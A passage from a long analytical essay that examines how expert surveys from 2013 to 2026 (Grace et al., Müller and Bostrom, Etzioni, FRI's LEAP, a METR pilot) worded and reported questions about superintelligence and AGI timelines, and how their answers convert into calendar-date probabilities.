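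| Speed-up | "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" | "explosive global technological improvement" | "dramatically increased" in the text, "explosive" in a figure caption |
| Argument | "broadly correct", if AI does nearly all research | "broadly correct" | a speed-up "within 5 years of HLMI", in a figure caption |

Neither paper mentions cost when it summarizes the superintelligence question, and both at some point replace professions with tasks. Each change makes the event sound harder to achieve. A machine could be a vastly better nurse overall but only as good as a person at the task of calming a frightened patient. Readers of the summaries will therefore think researchers gave a 60% chance to something more extreme than the survey described.

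The word "explosive" also makes the speed-up sound more extreme. A rate that rises tenfold over thirty years grows by about 8% a year, which is fast, but most people wouldn't call it an explosion.

In 2017, Grace and colleagues wrote that explosive progress after HLMI "is seen as possible but improbable". This fits the two-year medians of 10% and 20%, the only ones discussed in the main text. The surveyed researchers thought a dramatic speed-up very likely within thirty years, but that median, 80%, is in a table at the back. Their median of 50% for superintelligence within thirty years isn't in the paper's results, although AI Impacts published it on its website.

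The 2025 article gives both periods and concludes that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave it substantial credence. Whether that's right depends on how quickly an explosion has to happen. The median participant expected neither superintelligence nor a speed-up within two years of HLMI, but the median probability of each within thirty years was above 50%. Two years is closer to the usual idea of an explosion, but the article doesn't say that its conclusion depends on the deadline. There was also no single median participant, since three separate groups answered the questions.

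The caption about the argument has more serious problems. It reports that a majority of respondents since 2016 have thought it "quite likely", "likely" or "about even chance" that progress becomes more than ten times faster "within 5 years of HLMI being achieved". But HLMI does not appear in the argument, which begins with AI doing nearly all research. Respondents probably had HLMI in mind, because the questionnaire published by AI Impacts puts the three questions under a shared introduction that defines it. Even so, they were judging whether the argument was broadly correct. The argument is only about what could happen if AI did nearly all research, so a researcher could agree with it without predicting that progress would speed up.

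The majority depends on counting "about even" with the likely answers, which gives 53% in 2023. But 71% thought the argument "about even", "unlikely" or "quite unlikely" to be correct, so the same results support either caption, much as Etzioni's results supported both his headline and Dafoe and Russell's parody of it. For 2016, even the first majority is doubtful, because the 2017 paper's figures add up to exactly 50%.

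The chart also pairs "quite likely" with 0–20% and "quite unlikely" with 81–100%, whereas the questionnaire has "quite unlikely (0-20%)" and "quite likely (81-100%)". The 2017 paper printed the labels correctly. In 2023, sceptics outnumbered believers by 47% to 29%, so a reader who relies on the wrong half of each label will conclude that believers were ahead.

### The unpublished 2024 wave

Grace wrote in the FAQ, posted on October 31, 2025, that she had run the survey a fourth time in 2024 and that results were "coming soon". AI Impacts lists no later post on its blog. A December 2024 post there by Ben Weinstein-Raun reanalyzes the 2023 answers.

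*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. It cites the journal article as "Grace et al., 2025", which could easily lead readers to think the answers date from 2025. It also says the survey's estimate for the full automation of labor requires "economic deployment", though the questionnaire told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

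The latest published answers to the superintelligence question are from October 2023. Grace says she has used almost identical questions in every wave, so the 2024 results should show whether the lag medians stayed the same for another year.

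## Questions about scenarios and rates of progress in place of superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run a series of expert surveys since 2025. FRI prefers questions that someone can score later. "When will superintelligence arrive?" is hard to score because people may never agree that it has arrived. In two projects, FRI instead described very advanced AI by listing what it might be able to do in 2030 and by measuring how fast it improves.

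### Three descriptions of 2030

FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first three waves of answers from 339 experts, who included computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The panel is therefore much more mixed than the machine-learning authors whom Grace's team surveyed. FRI also questioned the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

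In the first wave, respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. Each filled several paragraphs, and these are some of the main items:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; people still make the breakthroughs | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion parts | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
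| Freelance programming | About half of jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept and edit as usual | Pulitzer-caliber novels |
| Home robots | Slowly load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | Do it in any US home, as fast as most people | Do it anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing too |
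| Cars | None can drive everywhere | Robo-taxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robo-taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

A capability counts if an AI system has it, is about as reliable as a 2025 professional, and costs no more. As in Grace's surveys, respondents had to ignore whether anyone would adopt the technology.

In the rapid scenario, AI can compete with "the best human minds and workers" and surpass them. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence also compares AI with the best humans, but the scenario's threshold is mostly lower. For example, the scenario includes writing a Pulitzer-caliber novel, which a machine could do by matching a very good novelist, without being far better than all novelists. The scenario also includes physical skills such as plumbing, which Bostrom's 2014 definition doesn't require.

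A list like this is much clearer than "greatly surpasses", but it may come true only in part. Suppose that in 2030 no freelance programmer can outperform AI and AI writes prize-winning novels, but robots still need help with the dishwasher. Two rows of the table then match "rapid" and one matches "slow". Somebody who averages the three will choose "moderate", which describes none of them. FRI told respondents that progress might be uneven and asked for the best overall match, but it didn't say how much weight to give each capability, so two people who expect the same capabilities could still choose different scenarios.

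### A forecast of other people's votes

FRI asked the experts to predict a future vote, rather than to say how likely each scenario was. The question was "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress?" FRI will resolve it in December 2030 by asking the panel, or a similar one, which scenario best matches AI's capabilities. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow", which leaves about half for "moderate".

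The 23% is a predicted share of votes, and people with very different beliefs about AI can arrive at it. Here are three hypothetical experts:

| | Chance that progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it is | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| B | 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 6% | 23% |

Expert B's expected share is 0.25 × 80% plus 0.75 × 4%, or 23%. C thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as A does, but expects many panelists to refuse to admit that it happened. An expert could even be certain how capable AI will be in 2030 and still predict 23%, because that level falls between two scenarios and they expect the panel to split.

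The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. B should answer 23% if the penalty grows with the square of the error, but 4%, the share they think most likely, if it grows in proportion to the error. The blogger titotal pointed this out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and reported that FRI uses the squared error. Few respondents are likely to have worked through any of this during a long survey.

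Predicting votes also requires knowing who will vote. The question described the panel as 10% economists and 15% industry experts, but these groups made up about 20% and 22% of the 339 people in the published results. This mismatch probably matters little, because Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the groups' forecasts. If the panel's makeup has changed significantly by 2030, FRI plans to recruit voters in the original proportions.

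The question was easy to misread. Respondents first read a question about votes, then an instruction to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views", which sounds like a request for their own opinion. They then read three long descriptions, with no reminder that they were predicting votes. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question. titotal concluded that nobody can be sure which question the respondents thought they were answering.

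### The correction

The report came out on November 10, 2025, and made the same mistake, stating that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world most like the rapid scenario. On November 14, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticized the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Bouchard first objected to the scenarios, and six days later added that if a model predicts Joe Biden will win 55% of the national vote, his probability of winning the election is certainly not 55%.

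Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied within days. He agreed that the summaries should have included the words "best matching" but defended presenting the results as probabilities. After further discussion with titotal, FRI had changed the text by December 2 to say that "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

FRI still defended the question. According to titotal, the team argued that an expert's opinion of how fast AI progressed can't be scored objectively, but a count of votes can. They also said that they trusted the panel as a whole more than any one member, and that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. The first argument is a good reason to ask about votes, but not to ask *only* about votes. titotal suggested asking first for the expert's own probability and then a question that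 FRI can score, which would have separated A from C.

Bouchard objected that the "slow" scenario already assumes a lot of progress, and that offering nothing lower might pull everyone's answers upward. The worry is reasonable, since FRI itself had found in 2023 that example odds in a question could change the answers enormously. Murphy replied that respondents who expected less than the slow scenario could still choose it as the best match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it.

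In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard guessed that AI had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the slow scenario by the end of 2030. This soon looked far too low for software. The slow scenario requires success at only about half of eight-hour jobs, and in May 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that one model succeeded 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert about three hours. Bouchard's guess was more plausible for household robots, for which the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of mid-2032.

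### How 23% became a verdict on superintelligence

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported the figure before the correction, saying that the experts had given the tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". The article treated superintelligence and AGI as the same thing, and described the rapid scenario as "pretty much mirroring" what Silicon Valley means by superintelligence. It also claimed that most experts in the study disagreed that AI would reach superintelligence by 2030, but the study did not include that question, and an average does not show what most experts think.

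FRI had encouraged this reading. The report's abstract contrasts the panel's forecasts with lab leaders' warnings about "imminent artificial superintelligence", though none of the questions was about superintelligence. Yet Murphy told Bouchard that "this question was not designed to capture the extreme possibilities for AI progress". Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is above the range of the three scenarios, and Murphy explained that by "extreme" he meant anything above or below that range.

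The corrected wording did reach some readers. In a December blog post, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it, including the part about what panelists will say.

"Rapid" is the top scenario, so anyone who expected superintelligence by 2030 would normally choose it, as would anyone who expected machines only as good as the best people. The probability of "rapid" should therefore be an approximate upper limit on the probability of superintelligence by 2030, but we can use that limit only if we have a probability for "rapid".

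### The same scenarios as probabilities

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues gave the same three descriptions of AI progress to economists and others between October 2025 and February 2026, and asked how likely an expert panel was to judge each one the best match. The average probability given to "rapid" was 14% among 69 economists, 16% among 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 13% among 38 superforecasters and 18% among 401 members of the public.

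This is still a question about a panel's judgment, but the answer is at least a probability. The instructions also told respondents to consider how capable AI might be and how much the experts might disagree about it. However, they included LEAP's preliminary result, in which the average expert expected 22.3% of panelists to choose "rapid". Respondents without a strong opinion could have started from that number and adjusted it. The earlier problem also partly remained, because a figure caption in the paper describes the answers as probabilities that a scenario comes closest to "the real world in 2030", without mentioning a panel.

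LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of this survey in February 2026. Its 231 experts gave "rapid" a median of 20%, compared with 10% for the 121 experts in the main survey. The panel's median was close to its earlier 23%, even though FRI now asked for a probability instead of a predicted vote share. If predicted vote shares exaggerate low probabilities, as titotal's examples suggest, we might have expected a larger drop. Perhaps most panelists had already been giving probabilities, or perhaps eight months of AI progress had raised their forecasts and hidden the effect of the new wording.

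The economic forecasts suggest that few respondents pictured anything like an intelligence explosion. The median economist expected the US economy to grow 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if the rapid scenario came true, only one percentage point more than without that assumption. The AI professionals expected 5.3%. Respondents either imagined machines less capable than a superintelligence or thought that even extremely capable machines would change the economy slowly.

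### AGI by majority agreement

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, FRI asked about artificial general intelligence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI meant a commercially available system that met two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
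2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

Experts estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. This avoids the problem with the 2025 question, because majority agreement is a definite event that experts can give a probability. The median expert gave it an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it 80%, with a median year of 2047.

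Quoting 2050 as the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance leaves out the condition. For a person who gave exactly the median answers, the unconditional chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

These dates look late compared with those in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2047. Unlike HLMI, AGI under LEAP's definition need not do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost five times as much as a worker. The 90th-percentile requirement makes LEAP's definition slightly stricter, and some experts may have allowed for years of argument before most of the panel agreed. The two groups of respondents were also quite different.

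A machine can meet LEAP's definition of AGI while performing worse than the best 5% of lawyers, doctors and engineers, which is well short of superintelligence. A footnote to FRI's post instead defines AGI as a system that "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That standard is much higher, though it sets no margin by which the system must outperform people. Respondents probably saw the detailed definition with the percentages, but a reader who relies on the footnote will think the experts were forecasting something closer to superintelligence.

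FRI also repeated a question from 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. It uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. In the 2026 wave, experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%. This is not a forecast of superintelligence, because the scale measures AI's impact rather than its ability.

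The panel also forecast when AI would reach the rapid scenario, but the post gives no results for that question. None of the questions with reported results is about machines far more capable than the best humans.

### Indicators of an explosion

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its fourth survey wave, in November and December 2025, to address the idea that AI might set off an "explosion of AI capabilities" by improving AI. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the indicators, which included scores on a programming test, junior hiring at technology companies, company value per employee and the capacity of large data centers.

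Concrete questions, such as those about test scores, have the advantage that forecasts can be checked sooner than forecasts about superintelligence. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which showed within weeks that the median forecast had been far too low.

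The miss's implications for an intelligence explosion are less clear. A reader pointed out under the post that the section then had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and earlier models had already solved three of the 15. The other indicators are even less direct. The median expert expected workers with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the biggest technology companies through 2040. AI could cause that, but so could outsourcing or a weak economy. Valuations per employee could rise sharply in a stock market bubble. FRI could score all of these forecasts without learning whether AI is speeding up its own development.

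### The pilot with METR

In August 2025, METR published a smaller pilot survey that addressed that speed-up directly. METR and FRI had asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029.

The survey defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power spent on a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Under the survey's definition, progress has tripled in speed if effective compute grows by at least as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

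This triples the pace, but it requires far more than three times the annual growth. If effective compute had grown fourfold each year from 2018 to 2024, it would have grown about 4,100-fold in all. Growing that much in two years would take a 64-fold increase each year (4 × 4 × 4).

The experts gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. The survey then asked for the same probability on several assumptions about what AI could do by 2027:

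- **AI beats human researchers on a set of day-long research tasks.** Neither group thought this would tell them much, since many already expected it.
- **AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month.** The medians became 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.
- **A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers.** Experts now thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

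METR concluded that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, but nearly all the change came from the superforecasters. The experts may already have expected AI to succeed at such projects, or thought that success would make little difference.

The deadline could also have lowered their answers. If the whole two-year period has to end before 2029, it must begin by January 2027. An expert who expected AI to master month-long projects in mid-2027, and to triple the pace of progress a year later, should have given a low probability. A low answer is therefore weak evidence that an expert doubts there will be an intelligence explosion.

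The pilot is more precise than the question by Grace's group about whether an argument for an intelligence explosion is "broadly correct". Its respondents estimated the chance of a speed-up both with and without assumptions about AI's research ability, so readers can see how much the estimates depend on those assumptions. The answers are also probabilities of an event with a specified date. But the pilot's 20% can't replace the earlier percentages, because the older argument was about a tenfold speed-up in technology in general over five years.

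This definition still left room for interpretation. Nobody can directly measure how much computing power an old algorithm would have needed to match a much newer model, so the survey relied on the judgment of an imaginary panel of experts. In their written explanations, the surveyed experts generally took a tripling to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split. This may help explain why the groups disagreed so strongly about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up didn't close the gap.

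With eight experts, one changed answer can move the median noticeably. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. METR called the results "suggestive" and warned that some of the averages were fragile.

### Better than the best scientists

One other survey from 2025 defined AGI in a way that was closer to superintelligence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced abilities. As in Bostrom's 1998 definition, the AI must outperform the best humans, but only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and any margin is enough. The definition includes the ability that matters most for Good's feedback loop and leaves out the social skills that made Etzioni's definition so hard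 to meet.

Field asked respondents how much they agreed with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", rather than when they expected AGI to arrive. 42% agreed with that statement. Agreeing means believing both that AGI is far away and that it is too early to worry, so someone who expects AGI in 40 years could agree or disagree, depending on how long they think it will take to prepare.

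The survey also asked when people *should* build AGI. The most common answer was "eventually, but not soon" (42%), and 7% chose "never". Field labels these answers "desired AGI timelines", so a careless reader could mistake them for forecasts.

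## A delay after human-level AI or a calendar date

Two researchers could both give 2080 as the date for superintelligence but expect very different delays after human-level AI (HLMI). One might expect HLMI in 2079 and superintelligence within months, while the other expects HLMI in 2045, followed by 35 years of gradual improvement. The first thinks people will have almost no time to adapt to human-level machines before superintelligence arrives, while the second expects a whole generation to grow up with them.

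A question about the delay after HLMI would distinguish the two researchers. The first would put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI close to 100%, and the second below 50%.

Similarly, a Fellow who ticked "never" in Etzioni's poll may have thought that machines would never match people, or that they would match people but never become superintelligent. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist", so even someone who had just ticked "never" for HLMI could say what would follow it.

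Answers given as a delay after HLMI also stay useful when opinions about its arrival date change. A reader who expects HLMI in 2032 can combine that year with the experts' estimates of the delay and ignore the experts' dates for HLMI.

Other surveys split the question differently. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely its panel was to agree that AGI exists before 2100, and then in which year, assuming it happens. This separates whether AGI will arrive from when, but it doesn't separate reaching human level from going beyond it. The AGI-09 survey asked for a date for each milestone, including superhuman AI, and AI Impacts reproduces a chart of every participant's range of dates. Subtracting one milestone's date from another's gives a lag without asking participants to assume anything, but this doesn't work for participants who think superhuman AI will never arrive.

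### Imagining a world one doesn't expect

A lag question is meant to include researchers who think HLMI is unlikely, but they have the hardest time answering it. A researcher who gives HLMI a 2% chance this century has to imagine how she turned out to be wrong. Perhaps intelligence was simpler than she thought and one clever algorithm supplied most of it, in which case further progress might be quick. Or perhaps HLMI took a century of slow work, one field at a time, and the next step will be just as slow. If she would say 90% in the first case and 20% in the second, her answer could be anything in between, depending on how likely she thinks each case is. Her answer then gets the same weight as that of someone who has thought about HLMI for years.

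The question also doesn't specify when HLMI arrives, which could matter a great deal. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) is growing about tenfold a year. If that rate continues for two years after HLMI arrives, effective compute will increase a hundredfold. If HLMI arrives in 2075, long after a lack of money or electricity has stopped the growth, effective compute may increase very little over the next two years. The report treats both continued growth and a plateau by the end of the decade as possible. A respondent who takes the report seriously should give a higher two-year probability for HLMI arriving in 2028 than in 2075, but the surveys allow only one answer for both cases.

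### Adding the medians

The other drawback is that readers tend to forget the condition. Müller and Bostrom forgot it themselves near the end of their paper, where they wrote that the experts think superintelligence "is likely to come in a few decades", though they had not asked the experts that. Working out what the answers imply about dates requires combining the chance of HLMI with the chance that superintelligence follows.

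The blog Wait But Why (2015) attempted this in a post on superintelligence. It took 2040, the survey's median date for an even chance of HLMI, and guessed that the median respondent would have given superintelligence an even chance within 20 years of HLMI, which led to a date of 2060. The post described this as speculative. The guess of 20 years was sensible, since a straight line from 10% at two years to 75% at 30 years crosses 50% after about 19 years.

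Adding the median time to HLMI and the median lag can give the wrong median for the total. Suppose HLMI is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 90 years, and the lag is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 60 years. The medians are 20 and 10, which add up to 30. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 15, 20, 25, 30, 70, 80, 95, 100 and 150 years, so the median total is 70 years. The medians would add up exactly if both sets of possibilities were symmetrical, but AI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates.

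### From lags to a date, step by step

A better conversion takes each year in which HLMI might arrive and calculates how much time that leaves for superintelligence to follow by a target date. 2041 is a useful target because Etzioni's 25 years end in March of that year. The calculation assumes that probability rises in a straight line between the points the survey asked about, and that the lag doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.

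For Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors, it goes like this:

1. **HLMI.** The medians are 10% by 2024 and 50% by 2050. The chance therefore rises by 40 percentage points in 26 years, or 1.54 points a year. In the 17 years from 2024 to 2041 it rises by 26.2 points.
2. **The lag.** The medians are 5% within two years of HLMI and 50% within 30. After the first two years, the chance rises by 45 points in 28 years, or 1.61 points a year. Seventeen years after HLMI it is 5 + (15 × 1.61), or 29.1%.
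3. **Early HLMI.** If the first 10% falls in 2024, superintelligence has 17 years to follow. That contributes 10% × 29.1%, or 2.9%.
4. **Later HLMI.** If HLMI arrives between 2024 and 2041, superintelligence has somewhere between 17 years and no time at all. The lag curve averages 2.5% over its first two years and about 17% over the next fifteen, which makes 15.3% overall. That contributes 26.2% × 15.3%, or 4.0%.

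The total is 6.9%. This puts all of the first 10% in 2024, although HLMI could have come earlier. Spreading that 10% evenly from 2013, when the authors answered, leaves more time for superintelligence and raises the total to 7.8%.

The same steps work for the whole sample, except that its HLMI line bends in 2040. After that year the chance rises more slowly, from 50% to 90% in 2075.

| | Most cited authors | All respondents |
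|---|---|---|
| Early HLMI | 10% by 2024 | 10% by 2022 |
| Chance that superintelligence follows by 2041 | 29.1% | 49.5% |
| Contribution | 2.91% | 4.95% |
| HLMI between then and 2041 | 26.2% | 41.1% |
| Average chance that superintelligence follows by 2041 | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Contribution | 4.01% | 11.43% |
| **Superintelligence by 2041** | **6.9%** | **16.4%** |
| With early HLMI spread evenly from 2013 | 7.8% | 17.4% |

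Using the whole sample's mean lag answers (19% and 62%) instead of the medians (10% and 75%) changes its 16.4% only to 17.0%.

The same method shows how far off the two summaries were. For the whole sample, the chance of superintelligence by 2060 is between 41% and 48%. It is a range because the survey had no question about what happens more than 30 years after HLMI. If superintelligence hasn't come by then, the low figure assumes that it never does, and the high figure assumes that it comes immediately. Either way, the chance passes 50% during the 2060s. Wait But Why was only a few years early, and Müller and Bostrom's "a few decades" is right only if it means about five decades.

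### Beside Etzioni's 7.5%

According to AI Impacts, 7.5% of the Fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within 25 years. The most cited authors' answers imply a 7% to 8% chance over almost the same period. Dafoe and Russell had called the two surveys "entirely consistent", and these nearly identical figures seem to confirm that.

Etzioni presented his poll as a correction to Bostrom's picture of expert opinion, but the Fellows he polled gave answers consistent with those of the senior researchers in Bostrom's own survey. Converted to calendar dates, the senior researchers' answers made superintelligence by 2041 unlikely. The same conversion gives a chance of 0.6% to 1.5% by 2026, and no Fellow chose the next ten years.

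But the close match is partly luck, because the 7% to 8% is a probability and the 7.5% is a share of people. If all 80 Fellows had put the chance of superintelligence by 2041 at 7.5%, none of them would have chosen a date before then, and Etzioni would have reported 0%.

The Fellows' average probability could have been far from 7.5%. If each chose an early date only when they thought superintelligence by 2041 more likely than not, the six who did put the probability at 50% to 100%, and the other 74 put it at 0% to 50%. The average among all 80 could then be anything from about 4% to 54%. The conversion would contradict the poll only if it gave a figure outside that range.

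The most cited authors' figure is also rough. It combines four median answers, and possibly no respondent gave all four. Multiplying typical answers can also give a different result from averaging what each person's answers imply. Suppose half of a group gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2035 and superintelligence a 60% chance soon afterwards, and the other half gives 20% and 10%. The average answers are 50% and 35%, which multiply to 17.5%. But the first half's answers imply 48% and the second half's imply 2%, so the group's average is 25%. Anyone with the individual answers could do the calculation person by person.

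Even for a single expert who does hold all four opinions, the result depends on assuming that the date of HLMI and the lag after it are independent. The chance by 2041 rises to about 19% if the earliest dates always go with the shortest lags, as they might if HLMI arrives during rapid growth in computing power, and falls to zero if the earliest dates go with the longest lags.

The surveys are compatible and probably reached people with similar views, but a match to within half a percentage point is no better evidence of that than a match to within five would have been. Only six of Etzioni's 80 respondents gave this answer, and in a random sample of that size the true share could easily be anywhere from 4% to 15%. Etzioni's definition was also stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, which should have lowered the share. He asked three years later, after AI had made good progress, which may have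 raised it.

### Where the clock starts

A lag has two ends, and a survey can change it by moving either one. Imagine a world with only three fields of work, in which AI progresses like this:

| Field | AI matches a typical professional | AI far surpasses the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2025 | 2030 |
| Law | 2030 | 2040 |
| Plumbing | 2050 | 2060 |

Everyone in this world could agree on all six dates and still disagree about the lag:

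| Human level requires | Superintelligence requires | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| most fields (2030) | most fields (2040) | 10 years |
| most fields (2030) | every field (2060) | 30 years |
| every field (2050) | every field (2060) | 10 years |
| every field (2050) | most fields (2040) | minus 10 years |

Müller and Bostrom's definitions resemble the first row, and Grace and colleagues' definitions resemble the third. In either survey, a machine that meets the definition of superintelligence has also more or less met the definition of HLMI, so the lag from HLMI to superintelligence can be zero but shouldn't be negative. The fourth row combines Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI with Müller and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

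Genewein and colleagues, including Allan Dafoe, set human-level AI and superintelligence further apart than any of the surveys do. Their AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They note that a system with only expert-level ability across a broad range of tasks would fall between the two, but would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. A delay measured from that system would be shorter than one measured from their AGI.

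The surveys also leave open which year's humans, using which tools, a machine must surpass. Müller and Bostrom asked about "every human" without specifying either. Thirty years after HLMI, surgeons may do better work because they have excellent AI assistants. A machine could then far surpass every surgeon of 2013 without far surpassing the surgeons of its own day. Genewein and colleagues keep the human standard from rising by giving their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010.

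Forecasts on the website Metaculus show how a stricter starting point can make the lag negative. In 2026 its users' median date for the first "weakly general" AI was September 2027, and they expected superintelligence 28 months later, in January 2030. That is ten months before their median date for a more demanding "general AI system", November 2030. The January 2030 date is rough because it comes from adding medians, and far fewer people answered the lag question than the other two. The range shown beside the 28 months also runs from 8 to 117 months, so many users presumably expected superintelligence to come after the more demanding system.

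Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. Someone who expected HLMI in 2047 and superintelligence within 30 years of it would expect machines to be "vastly better" than people at all professions by 2077. If that person also accepted the 2116 date, those machines would be unable to take over some professions for another four decades. Different people answered these questions, so no respondent necessarily held all these views.

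### Theorems before towels

By late 2026 it was very clear that AI doesn't improve evenly. If it did, all of this would matter less, because AI would reach the level of a typical mathematician, lawyer and plumber at about the same time, and the delay would start in about the same year under every definition of human level.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem referred to in the title of Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in a language that computers can check. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians confirmed that several checking programs had accepted it. Two weeks later, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that robots were at last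 learning to fold a single towel.

AI researchers had expected the opposite order. In 2023, respondents to Grace's survey thought AI had at least an even chance of being able to fold laundry within ten years. They thought only a few tasks would probably take longer, including solving a Millennium Prize problem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

The robots' difficulties extend beyond their hands. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models by putting them in charge of a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about these situations as text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled the robot. One of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers had designed the tests to provoke failures, so this isn't a typical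 rate, but a human babysitter would make this mistake far less often.

Grace's definition of HLMI covers every task, so HLMI won't arrive until machines can also fold towels. That may happen soon. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports that across five benchmarks the best system now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. If the pace holds, Playground expects the best system to complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. Even that might be too expensive to count as HLMI, since $12 pays a worker who earns $20 an hour for 36 minutes, enough time for most people to fold many towels. Three months is also a short period to extrapolate from, and robotics forecasts have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote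 a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

By the time AI reaches human level at the last task, it will probably have been far ahead of people in mathematics for some time, and perhaps in most other intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar even under their weaker definition, and write that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks". The remaining lag is the time AI needs to become vastly better, or vastly cheaper, at the tasks it learned last. A respondent who gives a 10% chance of this within two years may doubt that AI can improve itself quickly, or may only doubt that household robots will be vastly cheaper than cleaners by then.

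This problem affects Müller and Bostrom's definition less, because it covers only most professions. But the definition makes it hard to tell when HLMI has arrived. If AI overtakes people in one profession after another over twenty years, HLMI arrives when the count passes half, and nobody could identify that day without a list of professions and a test for each. Uncertainty about the starting date matters more when measuring two years from it than when measuring 30.

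For anyone mainly interested in an intelligence explosion, it makes more sense to measure the delay from when AI can do the work of AI researchers, which doesn't require manual tasks such as folding laundry. Grace's third question had roughly that starting point, but it didn't cover how long the next step would take.

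## How much of the difference in answers comes from wording

The surveys differ in almost every choice that a question about superintelligence involves, and also in whom they asked and when.

| Survey | Respondents | Starting point | Threshold | Breadth | Comparison standard | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
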